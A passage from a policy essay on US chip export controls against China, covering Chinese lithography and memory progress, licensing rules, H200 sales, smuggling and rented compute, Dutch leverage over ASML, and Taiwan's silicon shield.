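| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | 2030 |
| James | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China 10 to 15 years behind | No date given |

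These forecasts differ less than their dates suggest. From 2006 until 2019, ASML had EUV machines that Patel could have called pre-commercial, so his EUV forecast is compatible with commercial production in the late 2030s. The forecasts differ mainly on DUV, where Patel expects fully Chinese machines several years earlier. But he doesn't specify how many there would be or whether they could make 7 nm chips at a good yield.

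ASML is only one case, and China might move faster than ASML did. China knows that tin works better than xenon, it can hire ASML's former employees and steal the company's secrets, and Chinese suppliers don't have to make a profit. China also has AI systems that can write control software and improve simulations, while ASML had none. AI Futures Project treats the effect of AI as a large source of uncertainty.

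ASML could rely on suppliers that were already the best in the world. Chinese suppliers are much less experienced, and domestic producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist for DUV printing. Even with its own EUV machine, China would still be vulnerable to an embargo if the machine needed Japanese photoresist.

### Signs that the chokepoint is closing

| Stage | Position in 2026 | Sign of real progress |
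|---|---|---|
| DUV lithography | A target of five machines a year | SMIC buys dozens a year for its most advanced production lines |
| EUV lithography | A prototype that makes light but no chips | A factory runs Chinese machines for months and sells the chips |
| Memory | Chinese HBM for about 240,000 Huawei chips | Huawei's output keeps growing without foreign HBM |
| Fabrication | Small dies and eight months to finish a chip | Larger dies at a good yield, finished in closer to three months |
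| Software | Chinese AI companies prefer Nvidia when they can get it | A leading company trains its best model on Huawei's chips by choice |

If Huawei has used up its foreign HBM by the end of 2026, its 2027 output will be the first good test of how much HBM CXMT can supply. Another 1.5 million chips with fast memory would mean that Epoch AI had badly underestimated either CXMT's output or the amount of smuggled memory, and taking some of the chips apart would show which. Huawei also plans to present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), but buyers won't be able to tell from a design how many stacks China can make.

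SMIC's purchases would be better evidence of progress in Chinese lithography than the manufacturers' announcements. SMIC loses money on every wafer that a bad machine ruins, so it would be unlikely to use Chinese machines for its most demanding layers unless they worked or the government forced it to. Its yields would help show which was the reason. The source of the machines' lenses would matter too, since production that depends on smuggled Zeiss parts can't grow very large.

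## What American chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese companies own a small and shrinking share of the world's AI compute, and some of their best laboratories are short of compute, yet their models come close to the best American ones. There is no public sign that the restrictions have changed any Chinese government policy. They have had much more effect on the decisions of companies in Taiwan, Malaysia and other places outside China.

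### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An export licence is permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to supply a particular item to a particular customer. Most American exports don't need one. Whether a product needs a licence depends on what it can do, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

For AI chips, BIS relies mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

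TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

A data-centre chip generally needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. BIS also controls some slower chips that have high performance relative to their area.

The Entity List adds restrictions based on who the customer is. Suppliers need a licence to sell American products to Huawei or any other listed company, even products that other Chinese buyers can purchase freely.

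Two further rules extend American law to products made abroad. The de minimis rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for sales to China. If a $30,000 chip contained $3,000 of such parts, the share would be 10% and the rule would not apply. American design work and the American machines that etched the chip don't count towards the 25%, because they are not parts inside the chip.

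The foreign direct product rule covers a powerful AI chip from any country if the maker used certain American software or technology, or if essential equipment in the factory is a product of American technology. Almost every factory that can make advanced chips has American machines. BIS wrote a version of the rule aimed at Huawei in 2020 and one for AI chips in 2022.

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell an H200 to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok:

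1. Origin: TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and could send it straight to Hong Kong, so the ordinary rules for goods leaving the United States would not apply.
2. Parts: The silicon is Taiwanese and the memory may be Korean. If controlled American parts account for less than 25% of the value, the de minimis rule doesn't apply either.
3. Production: Nvidia's engineers used American design software and TSMC used American machines. Since the chip's TPP is well above 4,800, the foreign direct product rule applies.
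4. Destination: American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so Nvidia needs a licence.
5. Customer: BIS can grant the licence, and it has approved sales to ByteDance. It would almost certainly refuse if the buyer were Huawei.

TSMC complies because it would struggle to run its factories if BIS cut it off from American machines, software and spare parts.

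### Chips designed to fit the rules

The rules of October 2022 covered AI chips, the equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans who worked in China's most advanced chip factories. They restricted an AI chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, which ended those sales. In December 2024 it also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

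Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of just under 2,400, about 15% of the H200's. But it could move data to and from memory faster than an H100, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed its decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

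By then China was no longer eager for the H20. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 offer

After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump went much further and said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The government would take 25%. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), BIS began reviewing applications individually in January 2026, and the government collected the 25% as a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. It probably used an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

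By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200 chips each, though most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

China was withholding import approval for Nvidia's H200 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources, says about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had told companies that they could get permission for limited numbers to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first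 for inference, the work of running a trained model.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October, but had since stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

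The sales figure is hard to reconcile with a stock of 600,000 chips. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $35,000, $2.4 billion pays for roughly 70,000 to 100,000 of them. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the sources may have overstated the stock. If the 25% tariff applied to the whole $2.4 billion, the US government earned about $600 million from the quarter's sales.

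### A licence rule for rented compute

A Chinese company that can't legally import certain chips can still train a model on them by renting time at a data centre in Malaysia. This was legal for years. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

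A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round export controls through "data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

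In H200s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have had a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company could still rent smaller groups of chips in several places, but Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as one if their owners connect them to share work. That makes it hard to train a large model within the limit.

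BIS took other steps to make the rule difficult to avoid. The de minimis rule offers no exemption, so putting an American chip inside a foreign server doesn't remove it from American control. A data centre that buys chips for a local bank may need a licence if it later rents them to Alibaba. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the customer is headquartered in the United States.

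Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they keep supplying the computing power without one, they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

### The MATCH Act in Congress

Congress may tighten the controls further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three bills to the annual defence bill: the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the AI Overwatch Act on chip exports. China protested that the bills threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures in early December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott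 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

The text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December includes versions of all three measures. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, said the drafters had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still forbid the use of American technology in several advanced tools that foreign companies can now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, to China for 18 months.

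None of this was law on 8 December, though the House could vote within days. The measures gained support after reports of a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress he had shared no sensitive information. The bill's timing is therefore weak evidence of whether lawmakers had learned anything new about how well the existing controls worked.

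### China's share of AI compute

Estimates of China's AI compute vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* adds up the leading chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei have sold to mainland customers in recent years. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official Chinese total and an older estimate from Epoch AI. *US vs China*, a website that collects statistics on the AI race, uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, which cover only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity.

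| Source | Estimate for China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 | Chip sales |
| Tao | About 15%, against 70% for the United States | An earlier estimate from Epoch AI |
| *US vs China* | 110,000 H100 equivalents in March 2025, against 850,000 for the United States | Known clusters |
| Tao | 788 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in June 2025 | Official Chinese figures |

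The 5% figure is probably the best, because a Chinese company can keep a cluster secret but Nvidia has to report its revenue. The official Chinese total of 788 exaflops is also reasonably consistent with it. An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so that total is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates from Epoch AI's data that companies worldwide have bought about 20 million H100 equivalents since 2022, and 5% of that would be about a million.

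All these figures measure peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion into H100 equivalents as Epoch AI, but warns that a chip's operations per second don't fully measure its performance. For example, Huawei's less mature software could leave a larger share of its chips' peak speed unused.

China's share fell over time, but that could have happened without controls, because American companies have been spending heavily on data centres. Prices are better evidence that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. They were asking more than 20 million yuan, or roughly $3 million, for a server with Blackwell chips. Eight B300s normally cost about $320,000, and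 the cost of the server's other parts can't explain most of the difference.

Both are asking prices from one unnamed person. Beijing's import limits must also have raised the price of H200s, but they explain the price of Blackwell chips less well, since the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell its best Blackwell chips to China.

### What Chinese laboratories have said

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its late 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Companies have an incentive to blame American restrictions for their weaknesses, but DeepSeek also had reason to play down a shortage that might put off customers. American laboratories also say that training compute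 limits their models.

More recent accounts come from unnamed people. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is a forecast of what the November rule could do, and Moonshot might find other compute.

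The same article reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Chip controls do not account for the whole delay, because part of it was due to American companies' defences against distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the restrictions on rented compute could push the release into 2027.

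Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, a shortage of chips has held Z.AI back less than one would expect from the number of chips it has.

### How close Chinese models have come

By one measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models almost disappeared while the controls were in force. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the gap at 2.7 percentage points, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The older figure is a range, apparently because it covers several tests, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

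A gap in test scores can also shrink because the tests have become too easy. Suppose an American model scores 80% and a Chinese one 60%, and two years later their successors score 97% and 94%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 3, but the newer American model may be just as far ahead on harder problems that the test doesn't include.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the best Chinese models may be up to nine months behind American ones, and attributes the lag to a combination of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. That is a long time in such a fast-moving field, but much less than one would expect if models depended only on how much compute a country owned.

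Several things may explain why Chinese models stayed so close. Their developers learned to train models more cheaply, copied some abilities through distillation, and used chips they had bought before the controls or rented abroad. They can also concentrate scarce chips on a few good models. The shortage would then affect them more when they serve large numbers of customers, which a test of one model's ability doesn't measure. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers losing access to both chips and distillation in November 2026. If they fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each loss contributed.

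### How chips get through

The 5% of world compute that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners excludes a lot of compute that Chinese companies can use. Estimates of smuggling vary because they rest on scattered reports and indirect data. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a low end of 290,000 chips' worth of compute.

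Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI found the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, or roughly 90,000 chips at $35,000 each. But some of the gap may have other causes, because customs offices don't always classify goods in the same way, and one may record where a server was made while the other records where it was sent.

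Chinese users can also gain access to chips through a company that is allowed to buy them. By 2025 Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, according to the New York Times, and American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had been diverted. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, inspectors would not have discovered this by counting them.

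Renting may have given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling did, but nobody has reliable figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the rented amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The estimate starts with the roughly 16 million owned by the main American cloud companies, then allows for what American AI laboratories rent. The upper figure is nearly half of the world's AI compute, so it can only be a theoretical maximum. Even the lower figure would add about two-thirds to the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies own.

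Chinese companies have a financial reason to rent chips abroad. Renting a B300 cost about $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to The Business Times. At that rate, eight would cost about $500,000 a year, so the $3 million asked for a Blackwell server in mainland China would pay for almost six years of renting abroad. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

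Chinese companies also bought heavily before rules took effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. BIS banned the main ones two months later. Huawei also bought large amounts of foreign memory before restrictions took effect, and Chinese factories did so with ASML machines. Edward Fishman warns that gradual restrictions allow this kind of stockpiling.

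### Selling, withholding and Huawei

Before the controls, Nvidia's sales left Chinese companies little of the domestic AI chip market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of that market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The decline supports his argument that restrictions help Huawei, although Beijing was also telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

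Renewed sales of the H200 could have shown whether access to American chips would slow Huawei down, but Beijing didn't let enough of them in. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, and an H200 counts as about one H100. If China approved 200,000 H200s, that would be less than a quarter of Huawei's output. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be about two-thirds, and the American allowance of up to 100,000 for each of ten companies, or one million in total, would exceed it.

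Even those sales might not have taken many customers from Huawei, which can't make enough chips to meet demand, so most of the H200s would have added to China's compute. Huang's plan could still work more slowly, by deepening Chinese companies' reliance on Nvidia's software. Beijing seems to have divided the market with this in mind. It would let companies train models on some H200s but reserve the job of running models, where Huawei is closest to competing, for Chinese chips.

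Weaker chips may provide a bigger test. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices (AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile). The cards comply with American export rules. If Beijing lets them in, they could take significant business from Huawei, because many would do the same work as Huawei's chips.

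Whether restrictions sped up Chinese chip companies depends on the restriction. Banning Nvidia's chips sends customers and money to Huawei, but banning lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory keeps Huawei from making enough chips to serve them. Huawei's output almost doubled in 2026, though partly thanks to stockpiled foreign memory, and China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls. The controls gave Chinese buyers a much stronger reason to accept worse chips and probably sped up some progress, but it is hard to argue that they have backfired so far, because Huawei's share of world production is tiny.

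A chip ban would help Huawei far more without controls on chipmaking equipment than with them. Supporters of strict controls therefore have good reason to care about the MATCH Act, even if it raises the risk of Chinese retaliation.

### Whose decisions have changed

The controls have probably had some success in keeping Chinese laboratories or weapons designers some months behind, at a cost to Nvidia. That delay gives the United States leverage only if it also changes a decision in Beijing.

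The H20 episode came closest to winning a concession from China. If Lutnick's account is right, China eased its restrictions on rare-earth magnets partly because the United States allowed H20 sales again. But China had tightened those restrictions during the same trade conflict, so the United States gave up a new control to undo Chinese retaliation. China made no known concession on Taiwan, its armed forces or its support for its own chip industry.

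Trump offered to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Chinese companies badly wanted them, but Beijing mostly refused them. A threat to stop the sales again would hardly have worried officials who were already keeping the chips out. Beijing may have been bargaining, acting as if China could do without Nvidia in the hope of being offered Blackwell chips, and the public evidence can't rule that out. Offering Blackwell chips would be a good test, but if China accepted, it would gain a lot of computing power before the United States learned whether it had gained any influence.

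Fear of a complete cut-off might also discourage China from attacking Taiwan, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe that effect directly.

Companies outside China have changed their behaviour much more visibly. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after one of its chips turned up in a Huawei processor, and Nvidia redesigned its products several times. Within weeks of the November rule, Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and Malaysia planned to alert data centres to companies on American blacklists, according to The Business Times. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% in the same month, possibly because Chinese customers were already leaving, though rental prices can move that much for other reasons.

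This is leverage even in the strict sense. A data-centre owner in Johor has until 17 February to decide whether to keep a Chinese customer without a licence. An owner who does so risks losing future deliveries from Nvidia, which no other supplier could soon replace.

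## Whether the Netherlands and Taiwan gain power from their chip firms

Hosting a chokepoint seems to have given the Netherlands and Taiwan only limited power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, but the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China mainly because the United States pressed it to. Taiwan, whose factories make almost all the processors for training AI, has agreed to help build up a chip industry in America. TSMC's factories in Taiwan may make a Chinese attack on the island less likely, but there is little direct evidence for this, and a blockade could let China exploit the world's dependence on them.

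### ASML's machines and the Dutch export rules

Export controls have covered EUV machines since 2019. The later dispute was about ASML's immersion DUV machines, which factories can use to make chips as advanced as 7 nm. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and encouraged its allies to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, replied in November that the United States couldn't simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too".

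President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch. Both governments then wrote rules based on overlay, the error with which a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. Overlay matters a great deal to SMIC, which prints its finest patterns in several passes. Dylan sets out the sequence:

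| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Issued licences that let ASML keep shipping to China through January 2024 |
| October 2023 | United States | Required licences for less precise machines, up to 2.4 nm, if they were going to advanced chip factories |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revoked licences for two of ASML's best immersion machines |
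| September 2024 | Netherlands | Extended its own rules to 2.4 nm |
| December 2024 | United States | Used the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

For the less precise machines, Washington cut the de minimis threshold from the usual 25% to zero, so ASML needed both American and Dutch permission even if a machine contained very few American parts. The Dutch regained sole authority over these machines in September 2024, but only by adopting the American limit.

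Meanwhile, China's share of ASML's sales doubled from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. China's share of the company's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% to 45%, and then to 70% in 2024. According to reports that Dylan cites, ASML shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

The scale of these sales surprised the Dutch government, even though it had issued the licences. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him the same month. One US official recalled that Wennink had blamed his own government. The Dutch government doesn't seem to have fully understood how ASML was using the licences.

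### What former officials remember

Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in the talks, and sorted their answers by theme. Dylan first checked that the two governments had disagreed, since leverage can't be judged from a negotiation between governments that want the same thing. The interviews supported the view that, without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted sales of the machines when it did. Dutch policy towards China was hardening, but it concentrated on reducing dependence on imports. ASML also spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so lost sales would have hurt other European companies too.

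Some evidence suggests that the Dutch influenced American decisions. The October 2022 controls put American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, at a disadvantage. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, said at the time that allies had asked the United States to put "skin in the game", and called the controls a "down payment". The Dutch then took five months to turn the January deal into rules, and ASML kept shipping for months after that.

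Much of the evidence for this power looks weaker on closer inspection. Dylan concludes that Washington would not have imposed the 2022 controls unless it had expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the five months were not a Dutch victory. The Dutch revoked the licences soon after American officials found out how much ASML was shipping.

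Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start. One official called it a "pistol on the table". When asked why they had waited, the former US officials mostly talked about alliances, which Biden had promised to repair. Some had also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

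The interviews record what a small group remembered some years after the event, and the essay's text does not give the number of interviewees. American officials might prefer to remember being generous to an ally than being afraid of one. As far as anyone has reported, the Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that the mere possibility of Dutch retaliation didn't worry Washington, but not of how it would have reacted to an open threat.

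The officials' talk of alliances may also understate ASML's influence. Washington courted the Dutch on chip controls because it needed their cooperation, which it would not have needed without ASML. The officials also credited other Dutch strengths, including a small, technically skilled team, its close contact with ASML, and Rutte's personal attention. This kind of influence is useful to a small country, but it depends on the larger country wanting to be polite.

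### American technology in a Dutch machine

The United States has a hold over ASML partly because it paid for some of the early research. Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV in 1996, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. In 1999 that consortium merged with one that ASML had formed with Zeiss. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and two years later it bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, which also held a licence. ASML still makes its EUV machines under a licence from the Energy Department.

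ASML also relies on American factories and engineers. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source, which has over 450,000 parts, in San Diego. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the tools that find defects in finished wafers. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. American designers use American software to design the chips inside its machines.

If the Dutch stopped delivering EUV machines to American factories, Washington could stop Cymer from delivering light sources to ASML, which would soon be unable to finish new machines. American chip production would suffer badly as well, but the Netherlands would be risking its most important technology company, and the United States could retaliate through finance or defence. A Dutch cutoff therefore fails the third of Dylan's conditions for leverage, that a country must survive escalation, and probably the second,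 that the target must lose more than the sender.

Dylan describes the American position as "structural power", the political scientist Susan Strange's phrase for the power to set the terms on which others produce and trade. *The Logistics of Hegemony* (2026) similarly treats the contest over chip supply chains generally as an adaptation of existing American power, not the start of a new order. The ASML case fits this view well, but it is only one case, and the Biden administration was unusually keen on allies. A Dutch government facing a less friendly US administration might decide it had less to lose.

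The case also provides little evidence about Dutch leverage over China. Beijing badly wanted ASML's machines, so the Dutch could in principle have asked for something in return for selling them. Once the United States claimed authority over the same machines, the Dutch could no longer promise deliveries on their own. They could, however, deflect some of the blame by telling Beijing that Washington had left them no choice.

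### The silicon shield

Taiwan has more at stake than the Netherlands. Supporters of the "silicon shield" theory believe that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island. They argue that China would hesitate to attack because its own industry would lose those chips, and that the United States would come to Taiwan's defence for the same reason. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (Liu, 2026) describes the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan as a source of both vulnerability and influence.

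The first half of the theory has become less convincing. Maremonti writes that China is gradually reducing its dependence, and cites a figure for Taiwanese advanced chips in the Chinese market that fell from over 61% in 2020 to 53.8% in 2023. It isn't clear whether this is a share of what China buys or of what Taiwan sells, and only a share of what China buys would measure its dependence. American export controls are better evidence, because China can't lose access to the best AI chips in a war if it already can't buy them.

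A rough calculation for one company's AI chips shows how uneven the losses could be. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million of them in 2026, on Epoch AI's estimate. Assume that Taiwan makes 90% of the dies, that every chip sells for as much as a B300 ($40,000), and that a crisis stops production for six months:

5.9 million × 0.5 × 0.9 × $40,000 ≈ $106 billion

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, or $4.8 billion over six months at that rate. Buyers elsewhere would therefore lose more than 20 times as many AI chips by value as Chinese buyers. The calculation leaves out phones, cars and everything else that uses Taiwanese chips, where China would lose far more. It also omits sanctions and disrupted shipping, which might cost China more than any shortage of chips. The total loss to the world economy would be much larger than $106 billion.

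The second half of the theory, that America would come to Taiwan's aid, has become more plausible as American companies have bought more AI chips. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the United States could end up at war with a nuclear power over factories. He thinks TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He largely accepts that Taiwan's chips could lead Washington to defend the island, but he thinks chip supplies do not justify a war with China.

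It is hard to test whether TSMC deters China from invading Taiwan or secures American support for the island. China has not invaded, but it didn't invade in the decades before TSMC became the world's leading chipmaker either. American support for Taiwan also predates the company. If TSMC does help protect Taiwan, its effect is hard to separate from those of the American navy, Taiwan's own forces and the difficulty of landing an army on the island.

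### What a blockade would do

China could interrupt the supply of chips without capturing or damaging a factory if its navy stopped fuel tankers from reaching Taiwan, which could eventually shut TSMC down. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and TSMC used roughly a tenth of the island's electricity in 2023, according to Maremonti.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was a mild example. Iran blocked the strait after American and Israeli strikes, and shipping through it fell by 80%. TSMC warned in April that energy prices could raise its costs. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and to avoid contamination, so the closure threatened that supply too. The closure was not aimed at Taiwan, which could still buy fuel elsewhere.

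In *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it*, Chandran (2026) reports that Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers recent supply shocks nothing compared with a serious interruption of Taiwanese chips. The size of the possible loss makes the shield attractive to Taiwan, but it could also help China. Beijing could let some ships through, hold others back, and offer to restore the world's chip supply once Taiwan made a concession. Taiwan's customers might then press Taiwan to give way. China would control the interruption, and Taiwan couldn't restore the supply alone.

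A blockade would be a dangerous way to bargain, because other countries could try to break it and China's own trade passes through the same waters. Larger fuel stocks would let Taiwan hold out longer. Donald Trump said in October that Taiwan had agreed to buy 30% of the gas from a planned Alaskan project for 20 years (張, 2026, *川普亞利桑那造勢集會再提台積電! 宣稱美將掌握全球50%晶片產能*). Tankers from Alaska would not have to pass through Hormuz, but they would still have to reach a Taiwanese port.

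### The silicon testudo

Pham and Scholten think the shield theory puts too much weight on TSMC alone. They argue that TSMC is also protected by its reliance on suppliers in many countries. If it made everything it needed in Taiwan, China could take over the factories and run them, which would make TSMC worth invading for. They call this protection the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, made the same point when he said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

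A captured factory needs every essential supplier to keep working with it. Suppose there are five, and each has only an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five go on supplying is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

This can work without any single government being especially brave, which helps because the Dutch government has not been. But the suppliers would not decide independently, because their governments are mostly American allies and would probably all act or all hesitate. Pham and Scholten also worry about this, noting that American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe and that China has been courting European leaders.

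The argument explains why China couldn't profit from seizing TSMC, which removes one reason to invade. That may not be enough to deter China, because Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the company and has nothing to do with chips. China might even accept the destruction of the factories. Its own advanced chips come from SMIC, whereas Nvidia depends on TSMC, so the loss could narrow the American lead in AI. This would be a gamble, since SMIC would presumably lose foreign parts and service as well, but American controls have reduced what China stands to lose.

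Pham and Scholten's case for limited American controls also depends on the risk of war being spread over many years. They concede that someone who expects the danger to be high now and low later might reasonably prefer to hold China back at once. They draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland, who found that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Chinese leaders who have watched a decade of new restrictions may no longer expect trade to continue.

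Blockades and other pressure short of invasion are harder to fit into the theory. Pham and Scholten think the suppliers could deter these too, if their governments made clear which Chinese actions would bring retaliation and what China would have to reverse to end it. No such public commitment exists for chip equipment. The Dutch could test the idea by threatening to stop servicing DUV machines in China if the Chinese navy surrounded Taiwan, and Washington would probably welcome the threat.

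### Taiwan's threat against South Africa

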